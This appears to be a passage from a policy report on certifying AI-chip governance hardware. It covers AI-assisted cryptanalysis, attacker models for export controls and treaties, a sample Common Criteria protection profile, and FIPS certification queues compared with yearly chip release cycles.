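Chips also have to exchange data fast, and any link that leaves an enclosure needs encryption. Petrie and Aarne estimated in 2025 that encrypting all traffic on an H100's fast links to other GPUs would take computing power equal to about 3 per cent of the chip's capacity, and encrypting all its memory traffic about 11 per cent. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode now encrypts the links between GPUs in a multi-GPU system, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). Encryption does not contain every break-in, however. In the scheme Petrie and Aarne propose, each chip uses one key for everything it sends, so an attacker who compromises one chip can read or fake messages from all the chips that send data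 to it.

### Whether AI makes a fixed score go stale

In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model had helped find new attacks on two cryptographic methods. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes both attacks. One significantly weakens HAWK, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers, and the other targets a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affects products in use. According to The Next Web's *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*, the attack on HAWK took 60 hours, and each finding cost about $100,000.

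The cryptographer Matthew Green cautions in *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (A Few Thoughts on Cryptographic Engineering, 2026) that the two results differ greatly in quality. *Measuring LLMs’ Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reports on a benchmark in which models also found a previously unknown way to recover keys from another cipher, SpoC.

These were mathematical problems, which a model can work on without physical access to a chip. Attacking a chip with a laser or a probe still takes equipment, sample chips and manual skill. But several of the worst failures of certified products, including ROCA and TPM-Fail, came from mathematical or software weaknesses, where AI is likely to help attackers most.

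AI models could lower a chip's score substantially. Suppose finding an attack used to take an expert more than four months, and a proficient person with an AI model can now do it in under a week. On ENISA's scale, the points for time would fall from 6 to 2 and those for expertise from 5 to 2. A chip that had barely reached AVA_VAN.5 with 31 points would drop to 24, enough only for AVA_VAN.3. The points for repeating a physical attack would change much less.

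In the cost example, cheaper discovery helps small attackers most. If AI reduced F from $5 million to $500,000, an owner of 100 chips with unique keys would pay $25,000 per chip instead of $70,000, and the attack would become worthwhile. An owner of 10,000 chips would save only $450 per chip. A regulator who had dismissed small smugglers because they couldn't afford the research would need to reconsider.

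Laboratories and chip makers can use the same AI models as attackers, and they also have the design files. This may give defenders an advantage before a chip goes on sale. After that, the owner can keep trying newer models against silicon that the maker can't change. A fixed score will therefore probably become outdated, starting with the part for finding the attack. Evaluators could allow for this by dating the score, reporting its two parts separately, and assuming that the attacker has the best publicly available AI models.

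### Which attacker to name

Certificates for export controls and for treaties need to assume different attackers. For export controls, the certificate could assume an attacker who owns the chips, has $10 million to spend and 1,000 chips to destroy, has every document that large customers receive, fully controls the server's software and does not need to hide the attack. The chip would pass if repeating any attack that the laboratory could find or foresee would cost more per chip than a smuggler could gain. The assumed budget is larger than most smugglers have because a smuggler can buy a method that someone else has developed.

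For a treaty with inspections, the attacker is a state that has hundreds of specialists and its own laboratories but must hide its tampering. The chip would not have to withstand the attack as long as inspectors could reliably detect traces of it. This is close to the standard Ansari recommends. A laboratory could test whether a chip meets it by altering some samples and asking independent inspectors to pick them out.

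The third possible attacker is a state that has openly abandoned a treaty and wants to keep using its chips. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat today's best enclosures. It would therefore be hard to justify certifying now that a chip can withstand this attacker, and a treaty that depended on such a certificate would need another way to respond if a member abandoned it.

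## Writing a protection profile for AI chip governance

Once a regulator has decided which attacker a chip must withstand, it can write that decision into a protection profile, a reusable statement of security requirements for a class of products. Vendors that claim conformance to the profile then have to meet the same requirements against the same attacker. No profile for AI chip governance appears to exist yet, but a simple example shows what one would involve.

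Suppose an AI accelerator contains a security block, a small separate circuit with its own signing key, clock and memory. The block answers location checks and signs a daily report of how many operations the chip has performed. It also stores the rules that determine what it reports, and accepts new rules only if at least three of five approving organisations have signed them. The attacker is the chip's owner, who has $10 million to spend, 1,000 chips to destroy and full control of the server's software.

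Part 1 of the standard, Common Criteria (2022), explains how to write a profile. The profile describes the product and its security problem, states objectives that would solve the problem, and translates those objectives into standard requirements. It must also include a rationale showing that each step follows from the one before.

### Where to draw the boundary

The boundary separates the target of evaluation, which the laboratory examines, from the "operational environment", which it does not. The author of the example could draw it in three places:

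| Boundary | What it covers | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Security block | The signing key, the clock, the rules and the check on approvals | The counters that measure the chip's work and the wires that carry the count to the block |
| Whole chip | Also the counters, the compute units and the paths between them | The host processor and its memory, and the links to other chips |
| Enclosed server | Also the host processor, its memory and the links inside the enclosure | Cables to other servers, and anything a technician does during a repair |

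None of these boundaries would reveal who is using the chip over the internet.

A boundary around the block would be the cheapest, because the block is small and a vendor could reuse it in several generations of chip. But the accelerator would then be part of the environment, and the profile would have to state, as an untested assumption, that the accelerator sends the block an accurate count.

An enclosed server would stop more attacks, including those using cheap devices placed between a processor and its memory, but its makers would first have to work out how to cool and repair it. The whole chip is therefore the best choice for the example. An accelerator such as the H100 has 80 billion transistors, but the laboratory would not have to examine them all equally, because Common Criteria distinguishes the parts of a product that enforce its security from the rest. Here those parts would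 be the block, the counters and the paths between them. For the rest of the chip, the laboratory would mainly check that it could not interfere with or bypass those parts.

Some designs make the narrow boundary impossible. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of redundant and varied security blocks spread throughout the accelerator, so that an owner would have to defeat many of them. A laboratory would have to evaluate most of the chip to evaluate such a system. Petrie and Aarne expect deep integration to make a mechanism harder to disable but harder for outsiders to audit. They suggest keeping the guarantee processor in its own area of the chip and publishing that area's design.

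### Assets, threats and policies

The author next lists the assets, meaning the things worth protecting. In the example, these are the signing key, the operation count, the clock, the rules and the list of approvers. The owner's models and data are assets too, because the block is close enough to the computation to leak them.

Common Criteria defines a threat as an adverse action that someone performs on an asset. The example has three main threats:

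- **T.KEY:** The owner extracts the signing key by opening the chip, measuring its emissions or disturbing its voltage, and then signs false reports on another device.
- **T.COUNT:** The owner makes the chip sign a report with too low a count or the wrong dates, by bypassing a counter, altering the count on its way to the block or changing the clock.
- **T.RULES:** The owner, possibly with the help of one or two approvers, installs new rules without enough approvals or brings back old ones.

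A complete profile would also include threats to the owner. For example, the approvers might introduce rules that hide pieces of a company's model in the daily reports. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* acknowledges that its chips would have to send messages of about 10 kilobytes, which could worry companies that keep their data centres disconnected from the internet. If each of 100,000 chips sent one such message a day, the messages could carry up to a gigabyte of data daily.

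Policies are rules that the product or its surroundings must enforce whether or not anyone attacks. They can come from a regulator or a legislature, so a profile is a good place for the details of an export rule. The example could have one policy requiring a report every 24 hours and another requiring three approvals out of five. The block can't force an owner to forward its reports, so the regulator would also need a rule about what happens when a chip's reports stop arriving.

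Common Criteria evaluation does not check whether a protection profile's author has chosen the right threats. The standard treats the security problem as "axiomatic", which means that deriving it falls outside the standard. If the author forgets that owners can change the clock, a laboratory can evaluate every product correctly without ever testing that attack.

### How one assumption can make the certificate worthless

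A protection profile often needs assumptions, since no product can protect itself against everything. The usual assumption that administrators are trustworthy is the most dangerous one for a governance mechanism.

The *Protection Profile for General-Purpose Computing Platforms* (2026), from NIAP, the US authority for Common Criteria, covers servers, desktop computers and laptops, and lists graphics processors among their typical components. Under its assumption A.TRUSTED_ADMIN, the product is not expected to defend itself against a malicious administrator. Elsewhere it describes administrators as "acting in the best interests of the platform owner". This reassures most buyers, but it is a problem for AI chip governance, because the owner may have an interest in defeating the governance mechanism.

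Suppose the AI chip profile made the same assumption, and one of the owner's administrators could use the server's management system to start the chip in a debugging mode that bypasses the counters. The laboratory would have to disregard this attack even if it discovered it. The chip could therefore still pass at AVA_VAN.5, and its valid certificate would be useless to an export-control agency.

The rules for writing profiles offer some protection. For each assumption, the author has to name an objective that the environment will meet. If the profile assumes trusted administrators, the objective would be that the owner hires honest ones and supervises them. A reader can then see that the profile relies on the owner, who is the potential violator, to prevent violations. Evaluators may also object to an assumption that is unrealistic for the type of product, but they might not object to trusted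 administrators because that assumption is so common. Common Criteria's *Errata Interpretation CC CEM 2022* (2024) notes that profiles vary in how far they trust administrators, but that authors typically assume administrators always follow the product's security policies.

The same assumption can appear in other forms, such as a locked room, a trusted network or unaltered host software. A protection profile doesn't have to include any assumptions, and the AI chip profile should make none about the owner, the owner's staff or the building.

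The AI chip profile would still need a few assumptions about people other than the chip's owner. It would have to assume that at least three of the five approvers keep their keys safe and refuse to help the owner cheat, and that the regulator's servers send random numbers nobody can predict. The manufacturer is harder to deal with. NIAP's profile assumes that the manufacturer's main signing key is secure and that the root of trust contains nothing malicious, because its integrity "cannot be verified". An export-control agency in the manufacturer's own country might accept those assumptions, but a rival government would not. The AI chip profile could reduce the problem by requiring each chip to generate its own key, which the manufacturer never sees, and by having the laboratory inspect the factory.

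### From objectives to requirements

Objectives describe the solution in ordinary language. The author then translates each objective for the chip into components from a catalogue, Part 2 of Common Criteria (2022). The names below come from that edition, known as CC:2022:

| Threat | Objective for the chip | Components |
|---|---|---|
| T.KEY | Keep the signing key secret, and destroy it if someone tampers with the chip | FPT_PHP.3 (physical attack), FPT_EMS.1 (emissions), FPT_FLS.1 (safe failure), FCS_CKM.1 and FCS_CKM.6 (creating and destroying keys) |
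| T.COUNT | Report the true count and dates, and prove which chip produced the report | FCO_NRO.2 (proof of origin), FPT_ITT.1 and FPT_ITT.3 (data moving inside the product), FPT_STM.1 and FPT_STM.2 (time), and a new component for counting |
| T.RULES | Run only genuine firmware, and accept only new rules with three approvals | FPT_INI.1 (secure start-up), FMT_MTD.1 (who may change settings), FMT_SMR.2 (separate roles), FPT_RPL.1 (reuse of old messages), and a new component for updates |

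Many components contain blanks, and a profile's strength can depend on who fills them in. For example, FPT_EMS.1 requires the product not to leak secrets through its emissions, but the author has to list the types of emission, the places where an attacker could measure them and the secrets at stake. If the AI chip profile left these blanks open, a vendor could list radio emissions but omit signing time, which TPM-Fail used to recover keys. The profile should therefore come with these blanks filled in.

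FPT_PHP.3 requires the product to resist named kinds of tampering by "responding automatically such that the SFRs are always enforced". SFRs are the security functional requirements in the profile, so the response a chip needs depends on what else the profile requires. In the example, erasing the key is enough. If the profile also required the chip to stop at a limit, the response would have to disable the accelerator too. An author who wants the accelerator disabled should state this in the profile so that the laboratory doesn't have to infer it.

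For trusted time, FPT_STM.1 requires only "reliable time stamps" and doesn't define "reliable". The profile could add that the clock may drift by no more than a second a day and must record any period without power. FPT_STM.2 leaves a blank for who may set the clock. In most products that would be an administrator, but here it should be the regulator, because an owner who made the clock run 10 per cent fast would make the chip's daily rate of work look about 9 per cent lower than it was. The regulator can also check the clock from outside by sending the chip a random number to include in its signed report, since the chip can't have signed the report before the number was sent.

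The catalogue covers key management better. FCS_CKM.1 specifies how the chip generates its key, and FCS_CKM.6 specifies when and how it destroys the key. Older profiles often use FCS_CKM.4, which still appears in CC:2022, for key destruction. ISO published a new edition of the catalogue, *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026), in May. The final draft no longer contained FCS_CKM.4, so a new profile should avoid it.

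### What the catalogue lacks

When no component fits, the author can write an "extended component" in the same format. The AI chip profile would need one for its most important claim, that the security block sees all the chip's work. The catalogue has components for recording events and for protecting the records, but none that requires a count of computation to be complete. A new one might read:

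> The chip shall count every arithmetic operation that its compute units perform, to within 1 per cent, in every mode of operation. If a counter fails, the chip shall mark its later reports as incomplete.

A laboratory could test part of this easily. Multiplying two matrices with 10,000 rows and columns takes about 2 × 10,000³, or 2 trillion, operations, so the evaluators could run the calculation and compare the chip's report with that figure. They would repeat the test at different numerical precisions, with the shortcuts that skip zeros turned on, after a sudden reset, and in any debugging mode they could find. They would also have to agree on whether a skipped zero counts as an operation.

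Tests like these cannot prove that no uncounted path exists. To prove that, evaluators would have to study the chip's design files and confirm that every compute unit has a counter and that no instruction bypasses it. The manufacturer regards these files as some of its most valuable secrets and changes them with each chip generation.

Petrie and Aarne describe a design that might be easier to check. Their "interlock" puts the guarantee processor on the accelerator's data path, for instance by modifying the network controller, so that nobody has to trust the accelerator's internal operation. The profile could then require all traffic to pass through the processor, which a laboratory can check at a few connections rather than in thousands of compute units. But the processor has to infer from the traffic how much computing the chip has done.

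The catalogue only partly covers rule updates. FMT_MTD.1 limits changes to named roles, and FMT_SMR.2 can prevent one organisation from holding two of them, but neither requires three organisations to agree. An author could write that condition into FDP_ACF.1, a general component for access rules, or define a new component. A new component would probably be clearer, because Petrie and Aarne want different kinds of update to need different approvers, and want some updates to change the approval process itself. A laboratory would have to check that no sequence of permitted updates could leave one party in control. For the firmware underneath the rules, the author could adapt the extended components for secure updates and recovery in NIAP's profile.

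For a security block added to an existing accelerator, the profile would also need to require that the block can detect whether it is still attached. Petrie and Aarne warn that such retrofitted hardware may be easier for owners to separate from the chip. In the example, the block is part of the same piece of silicon as the accelerator, which makes separation much harder.

### Choosing the assurance package

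The author also has to specify how thoroughly the laboratory will examine the chip. Part 5 of Common Criteria (2022) contains ready-made packages for this. A reasonable choice for the example is EAL4 with three additions: AVA_VAN.5, ALC_DVS.2 for stricter security at the sites that develop and make the chip, and ALC_FLR.3 for fixing flaws and telling users about them.

AVA_VAN.5 is necessary because an owner with $10 million can hire any specialist and buy nearly any tool the points method covers. A lower level would not require resistance to attacks this owner could clearly afford. The level has to apply to the counters as well as the key.

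EAL4 is the lowest package that contains everything evaluators need for AVA_VAN.5, including the design files. A higher level would mostly add documentation and mathematical models. That may be worthwhile for the check on approvals, because the check is small, its rule is easy to state mathematically, and a mistake in it could give the wrong party control of every chip. The profile could require EAL6 for that check and EAL4 for the rest.

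AVA_VAN.5 still does not measure the cost of defeating each chip. Part 4, which is new in CC:2022, lets authors write their own instructions for evaluators, so the profile could require the laboratory to estimate that cost and fail any chip that a smuggler could attack at a profit.

The main objection is that no laboratory is known to have tested a whole AI accelerator at AVA_VAN.5. Such testing might cost too much, or every current chip might fail. If so, a regulator should lower the level, perhaps to AVA_VAN.3, and keep the boundary around the whole chip.

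### Checking that nothing is missing

In the rationale, the author must match each threat, policy and assumption to at least one objective, and each objective to at least one threat, policy or assumption. The author must also match the chip's objectives and its functional requirements in both directions, and explain why meeting the requirements would be enough to achieve the objectives.

This exposes mistakes. If the author had drawn the boundary around the block alone, T.COUNT would have led to an objective that the accelerator report its work accurately. Because the accelerator would be outside the boundary, this objective would belong to the environment, which the owner controls. The rationale would then have a gap that no component from the catalogue could fill.

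The chip and the regulator share responsibility for countering T.KEY, since an owner might extract a key despite the chip's defences. The regulator's servers therefore have to reject a key that appears in two places. The profile would list this as an objective for the environment, but no laboratory would check whether the regulator did it.

Common Criteria allows a profile to reduce a threat rather than eliminate it, or to make sure that someone detects a successful attack in time to act. A profile for a treaty with inspections could therefore replace FPT_PHP.3 with FPT_PHP.1 (tamper evidence) and make regular visits by inspectors an objective for the environment.

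### What existing profiles offer

Much of the AI chip profile could come from existing ones:

| Existing profile | What to borrow | What does not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Security chips, used for smart cards | Detailed threats from probing, induced faults and leaked signals, with testing at AVA_VAN.5 | It protects a small chip and leaves most of the finished product to others |
| Secure subsystems in larger chips | A way to describe a protected block that shares silicon with other circuits | The rest of the chip is outside the boundary |
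| Dedicated security components | Key storage, attestation, erasure and a time counter | Vulnerability testing only at AVA_VAN.1 |
| General-purpose computing platforms | Firmware updates and recovery, and a boundary that covers a whole computer | It trusts administrators |
| Trusted Platform Modules (TPMs) | A hostile user among the threats, and almost no assumptions | A TPM reports only what other parts of the computer tell it |

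The profile for dedicated security components is the closest in purpose. It covers the part of a phone or other device that manages keys and identities. Dedicated Security Component iTC's *Evaluation Activities for collaborative Protection Profile for Dedicated Security Component* (2024) lists seven services: parse, provision, protect, process, prove, purge and propagate. "Prove" and "purge" roughly match the example's signed reports and key erasure. But the profile requires only AVA_VAN.1, so an AI chip could pass and still be vulnerable to an attack that a competent laboratory would devise in a week.

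NIAP's profile lists probing, fault injection and side channels as threats, but its basic use case for data-centre servers relies on the building for physical protection. A stricter use case adds physical defences but still trusts administrators. A vendor couldn't drop that assumption, because NIAP requires "exact conformance", which lets vendors add or remove only what the profile marks as optional. NIAP also forbids combining this profile with other profiles or add-on modules. An AI chip profile could therefore copy text from NIAP's profile but couldn't build on certificates issued under it.

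Strict conformance, which the TPM profile requires, would be better for the AI chip profile. Vendors could add their own protections, but they could not add an assumption that removed one of the profile's threats.

Standards beyond Common Criteria might fill some of the gaps. Ruiloba Portilla surveyed 84 standards and specifications for a mentoring programme project in autumn 2025 and rated 46 of them highly relevant to verifying AI hardware. Common Criteria received only a medium rating. The survey found strong coverage of attestation but no standard for tamper-evident logs of server activity or for rerunning a random sample of past work as a check. An AI chip profile could therefore cite an existing format for its signed statements but would have to define what a usage report contains.

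The survey is small, and AI models did part of the work. Ruiloba Portilla used three AI services to find the standards, and AI tools to sort and rate them and to analyse how well they met the requirements. A human checked the sorting and ratings. In the appendix, many of the explanatory notes are still next to the wrong standards. For example, the note about Common Criteria accompanies a report on AI supply chains. The list also omits the payment industry's terminal requirements, which are among the most relevant for tamper response. Only 14 per cent of the standards apply specifically to graphics processors, but this is less of a problem than it sounds, because another 56 per cent aren't tied to any type of processor.

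### Who writes a profile and who certifies it

Anyone can write a protection profile. NIAP wrote the profile for computing platforms, an industry consortium wrote the one for TPMs, and smart-card chip makers wrote the one for security chips. An international technical community, made up of vendors, laboratories, government agencies and academics, can also write a "collaborative" profile for use in many countries.

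A community usually starts with a few governments that want a common standard. For database software, the German and Swedish certification authorities wrote a short statement of essential security requirements and published it for comment in October 2016, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. The community then drafted the profile, revised it after public review and published it in June 2020. The community for dedicated security components also took almost four years. In 2023 the Common Criteria management committee approved a simpler process for setting up communities and developing their profiles.

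No existing community covers AI accelerators. In a letter to the international standards committee, CCUF (2026), the forum for Common Criteria users, lists nine active communities, for products such as printers, databases and encrypted drives. It named AI as a possible subject for a new community and put the idea on the agenda of its April workshop. The letter also mentions new standards projects on evaluating AI, but these cover AI functions and deep learning rather than the chips that run them. A new community would also face practical difficulties. CCUF complains that members moving their profiles to CC:2022 must also apply a 263-page document of corrections and interpretations.

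A community would give several countries a say in the profile, but it might require too little testing. Collaborative profiles need results that laboratories in many countries can reproduce, which favours fixed tests over open-ended attacks. Chip makers working alone could probably write a more demanding profile, as the smart-card industry did. But smart-card makers sell to banks and governments that want strong protection, while AI chip makers sell to the owners whom the mechanism is supposed to constrain.

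Dividing the work might solve this. The export-control agency or the parties to a treaty would write the threats, policies and assumptions, because later evaluations will not correct them. Engineers from chip makers and laboratories would then turn these into requirements. The group for dedicated security components worked in a similar order, and its first public draft covered only capabilities, assumptions and threats.

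A finished profile can itself be certified. A laboratory checks that it is complete and consistent, that its rationale holds, and that evaluators could test any extended components. A certification authority then reviews the laboratory's report. For the AI chip profile, the component for counting operations would probably attract the most questions, because "every arithmetic operation" needs a precise definition. The certificate means that the profile is sound enough to use. It does not mean that any chip meets the profile or that it covers every threat. For routine use at AVA_VAN.5 under EUCC, the profile would also need to be on the EU's official list.

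## Fitting evaluation into yearly chip releases

A finished profile is useful only if laboratories can test chips against it before the chips are out of date. NVIDIA began shipping the H100 in late 2022, and the chip received its FIPS 140-3 certificate around July 2026. By then its successor, Blackwell, had been on sale for well over a year.

### What evaluation costs and how long it takes

Laboratories quote their prices privately, so good figures are scarce. The table combines the few available estimates with rough assumptions.

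| Evaluation | Cost | Time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Criteria, basic levels | $100,000–300,000 | About 6 months | Cost is an assumption. Time is the limit NIAP normally sets for evaluations in the US |
| Common Criteria, AVA_VAN.5 | Over €1 million | 1–2 years | Cost is the European Commission's 2017 figure for a German smart-meter gateway. Time is an assumption |
| FIPS 140-3 | $200,000 or more | 18–30 months | An analyst's estimate from when the queue was longer |
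| PCI PTS | Low hundreds of thousands of dollars | 4–8 months | Assumptions |

The FIPS estimate, from ABI Research's *The State of PQC Support from HSM OEMs*, includes government fees, the laboratory and consultants. NVIDIA also has some experience with Common Criteria. sec-certs' *NVIDIA DRIVE OS Virtualization Software v6.0.9.3.1* records an EAL4+ certificate the Dutch scheme issued in February 2026 for software used in cars. The certificate's number suggests that the project was registered in 2025, so the evaluation probably took 14 months at most. Testing a whole accelerator against physical attacks would take longer.

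The time an evaluation takes is a bigger problem than its cost. Even a $5 million evaluation would add only $50 to the price of a $30,000 chip if the maker sold 100,000 of them. But a six-month delay would use up half of a yearly product cycle.

### The FIPS queue

After a laboratory submits its report, the product waits until a government reviewer is free. *Navigating the FIPS 140-3 Process* (Lawlor, 2025), a slide deck from the testing laboratory Lightship Security, estimates that about 15 people ran the whole validation programme. *Automation of the NIST Cryptographic Module Validation Program* (Celi, Calis and colleagues, 2026) says that testing and validation could take up to two years because of limited staff, incomplete submissions and ambiguous documents. According to sec-certs, one Motorola module joined the list in December 2022 and was still there at least 691 days later.

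In 2024 the programme tried to clear the backlog with interim certificates. According to NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program*, these covered modules submitted before January 2024 and lasted two years instead of five. A laboratory had to have fully tested the module and signed a checklist, according to the official notice reproduced by HCAI, a Californian state agency. Government staff then reviewed the submission for completeness. atsec's *Final Call to Submit for Interim Validation* (2024) describes the result as "reduced assurance".

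NIST's public list shows how many modules are in process, and sec-certs saves a copy most days. The counts below come from Lawlor, NIST and several of those copies, including sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP snapshot* (2024) and *FIPS 140 Modules In Process*.

| Date | Modules in process | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 13 September 2024 | 238 | sec-certs |
| 8 December 2024 | 185 | sec-certs |
| 24 September 2025 | 236 | Lawlor |
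| 5 June 2026 | 315 | sec-certs |
| 28 June 2026 | 295 | sec-certs |
| 10 August 2026 | 217 | sec-certs |
| 24 November 2026 | 182 | NIST |

The queue shrank while interim certificates were available and then grew again. The programme had planned to review 24 modules a month from January 2025, but Lawlor counted only seven new certificates in August and September of that year. He concluded that the interim certificates had not significantly shortened waiting times. The peak in June 2026 probably arose partly because the earliest interim certificates were about to expire and the remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates had three months left.

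Reviewers have since become much faster. NIST's *FIPS 140 Series Consolidated Validation Certificate* (2025) dates certificate 5098 to 30 November 2025, and atsec dates certificate 5470 to 6 August 2026, a rate of about 45 certificates a month. Lighter reviews may explain part of the gain. Lawlor reports that in October 2025 the programme planned "focused reviews" of some modules, such as Level 1 software, and hoped to clear its queue by mid-2026. An AI chip with physical protections would be a poor candidate for a lighter review.

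### One module's year in the queue

Amazon's Nitro cards handle networking and storage in its cloud servers. Their security engine joined the queue in May 2025, and sec-certs recorded each stage:

| Stage | Began | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a reviewer | 24 May 2025 | 329 |
| Review | 18 April 2026 | 25 |
| Laboratory answers the reviewers' comments | 13 May 2026 | 9 |
| Reviewers consider the answers | 22 May 2026 | 14 |

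The first stage, the wait for a reviewer, lasted almost 11 months. The record splits it into 301 days under one label and 28 under another because NIST renamed its labels in March 2026. The review and comments then took only 48 days. The engine received a Level 1 certificate on 4 June, according to sec-certs. An Intel networking module that joined the queue two weeks after Amazon's waited 250 days for a reviewer.

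A module that joins the queue now waits about a month for a reviewer. On 24 November 2026, NIST's list showed 12 modules waiting, eight of them for less than four weeks. The other four, all storage products from SK hynix, had been waiting since 2025. NIST does not explain the delay, but a review cannot begin until the laboratory pays a fee. NVIDIA's Vera security module joined the list on 21 August and reached a reviewer 26 days later.

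The review itself can still be slow. The Vera module spent at least 51 days in review. SafeLogic, which sells encryption software, submitted a module on 19 May. Archer (2026), in *CryptoComply 140-3 FIPS Provider with PQC Submitted to CMVP*, expected a certificate before the end of the year. Six months after submission, the reviewers were still considering the laboratory's answers, and about 50 other modules were waiting for their laboratories to respond to comments. A reasonable current estimate is therefore three to seven months from submission to certificate.

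The length of the list does not reliably predict how long a module will wait. The list was about as long in December 2024 as in November 2026, but Amazon's module, which joined in May 2025, waited almost 11 months.

A shorter queue would have solved only part of the H100's problem. The chip appeared on the list of products at laboratories in February 2024 and was still on a copy of the list that includes entries from July 2025. It therefore spent at least 17 months at that stage, although Lawlor says the testing itself takes two to four months for a typical Level 1 module. The public record doesn't show whether NVIDIA, its consultants or the laboratory caused the delay. On 28 June 2026 the chip was still waiting for a reviewer, and it probably received its certificate about a month later. Other products have also been slow to leave the laboratory. The oldest entries on NIST's laboratory list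 for 28 November 2026 date from March 2024.

### What NIST is automating

In the system Celi and colleagues describe, a laboratory first registers the module's features, and a server returns the requirements that apply. The laboratory submits its evidence in a standard format as the work proceeds, and the server immediately flags anything missing. NIST is introducing these tools in 2026 for both hardware and software, at all four security levels.

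A person will still check that each submission makes sense. Celi and colleagues give the example of a network switch submitted as a software module, which a reviewer should notice. Automation will reduce paperwork, but a laboratory will take just as long to drill into an enclosure or measure a chip's power use. The project began with first-time submissions and postponed those that only fix a vulnerability, but an AI chip would need fast approval for such fixes throughout its life.

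### How quickly chips are replaced

NVIDIA has moved to roughly yearly releases. The later dates in the table come from the roadmap it presented in March 2025.

| Generation | Shipments | FIPS 140-3 certificate for the accelerator |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100) | From late 2022 | About July 2026 |
| Blackwell | From late 2024 | None known |
| Blackwell Ultra | From 2025 | None known |
| Rubin | Planned for the second half of 2026 | None known |
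| Rubin Ultra | Planned for the second half of 2027 | – |
| Feynman | Planned for 2028 | – |

AMD plans a similar schedule, with the MI350 series in 2025, the MI400 in 2026 and the MI500 in 2027. Google has also released a new generation of its own AI chips about once a year.

Certification can fall behind yearly releases even at an experienced company like Apple. Apple released its OS 26 systems in September 2025 and their successors a year later. In late November 2026, four of its encryption modules for OS 26 were still in NIST's queue.

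Chips stay in use for years after newer ones are released. Large cloud companies typically spread the cost of their servers over five or six years. The research group Epoch AI, whose analysis Petrie and Aarne use, estimates that a chip generation stops being useful for frontier AI development 2.7 to 3.9 years after the next one is launched. On that basis, the H100 will remain useful for this purpose until between mid-2027 and late 2028, so its certificate, although late, still covers one or two years of useful life.

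### A calendar for one chip

This example uses assumed durations. A chip maker freezes its design in month 0, when it sends the final plans to the factory. The first samples come back in month 4, and a corrected version is ready in month 6. The chip goes on sale in month 12 and its successor in month 24. A laboratory needs four months to study the design and six to attack the chip, and the certification authority needs three to review the results.

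| | Profile exists, evaluation starts with corrected samples | Profile exists, evaluation starts during design | Work on a profile starts in month 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profile is ready | Before month 0 | Before month 0 | Month 44 |
| Laboratory studies the design | Months 6–10 | Months −4 to 0 | Months 44–48 |
| Laboratory attacks the chip | Months 10–16 | Months 6–12 | Months 48–54 |
| Authority reviews the results | Months 16–19 | Months 12–14 | Months 54–57 |
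| **Certificate** | **Month 19** | **Month 14** | **Month 57** |
| Time since the chip went on sale | 7 months | 2 months | 45 months |

The second case has a shorter review because the authority can check the design work before the attack testing ends. The third case assumes that the profile takes 44 months, as the one for database software did, counting from the first published requirements. By month 57 the maker would have released three newer chip generations.

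Without a protection profile, a vendor could write its own security target and still have a certificate by about month 19. But the vendor would then choose the threats and assumptions itself, and under EUCC it would probably need an exception to reach AVA_VAN.5. A regulator could also write a profile faster than an international community could, but other countries might not accept it.

This calendar holds only if the chip passes. If the laboratory in the first case found a serious hardware flaw in month 13, corrected silicon might take five months, new tests three and the review another three. The certificate would arrive in month 24, just as the successor went on sale, and the chips sold in the meantime would keep the flaw. In the second case, the laboratory might find the same flaw in month 9, when the maker could still postpone the launch.

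FIPS 140-3 would currently be a little faster. If laboratory work started in month 6 and took four months, and the government then took three to seven months, the certificate would arrive between months 13 and 17. If the government took as long as it did for Amazon, the certificate would arrive in about month 22.

### How long uncertified chips would remain important

Chips without a governance mechanism would remain in data centres long after the first certified chip went on sale. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with built-in mechanisms would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace those without them in frontier AI development, counting from when manufacturers begin serious work.

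Adding the mechanism to all the leading chip designs would take an estimated one to four years. Petrie and Aarne call this estimate rough because NVIDIA does not publish its design schedules, though some sources say a major design change takes three years. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to lose their importance, according to Epoch AI. If manufacturers started in December 2026, the transition would be complete between mid-2030 and late 2034.

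The second part depends on how fast companies buy new chips. If the world's AI computing power doubles every year, today's chips will provide one eighth of the total in three years. If it grows by only 50 per cent a year, they will take about five years to fall to that share. A slowdown in AI investment would therefore keep uncertified chips important for longer. Even a small share might be enough for a secret project, so a treaty would need to track old chips as well as new ones.

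Petrie and Aarne's estimate does not include certification. A profile adds no delay if it is finished before the chip design, but at the pace of earlier communities it would take almost four years, the top of the range for the design work. The simplest way to save time would be to start on the profile now, before any government has decided to require the chips.

Hardware that a third party adds to existing accelerators could be ready sooner, but it would need its own evaluation.

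### Ways to shorten the wait

Starting evaluation during design saves the most time without reducing testing. Lawlor advises vendors to involve a laboratory early in development, freeze the code before testing, and begin with the parts most likely to cause trouble. The chipmaker would have to show its plans to outsiders before launch and pay to repeat work whenever the design changed. A laboratory that has advised the designers may also be reluctant to fail their chip, so different staff or a different firm should attack the finished version.

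A maker could also certify one security block and use it in several generations. Lawlor recommends the smallest usable boundary and as much reuse as possible. However, each new manufacturing process changes the block's physical layout, which can change how well it resists probing and how much its power use reveals. The maker could avoid this by putting the block on a separate small chip in the same package and continuing to make that chip with an older process. The block's certificate would then remain valid while the accelerator changed every year. But the connection between the two chips would be exposed to the kind of attack that works on separate TPMs, and the certificate would not cover the counters.

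Composite evaluation would let the laboratory reuse the block's results and test only the counters and the connection in each new chip. If that cut the attack testing from six months to three, the certificate in the first case would arrive in month 16. The saving is limited because the laboratory would still have to test the counters, which are the part with no established test methods. If the first laboratory missed a flaw in the block, reusing the block would also carry that flaw into every later generation.

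Extending the existing certificate through a maintenance update is even quicker, but it suits only minor changes, such as a corrected manual or a small firmware fix. Treating a new accelerator as a minor change to the last one would be a mistake, even if the vendor says the security functions are the same, because the vendor's account of the changes could easily omit a new compute unit that nobody had connected to a counter.

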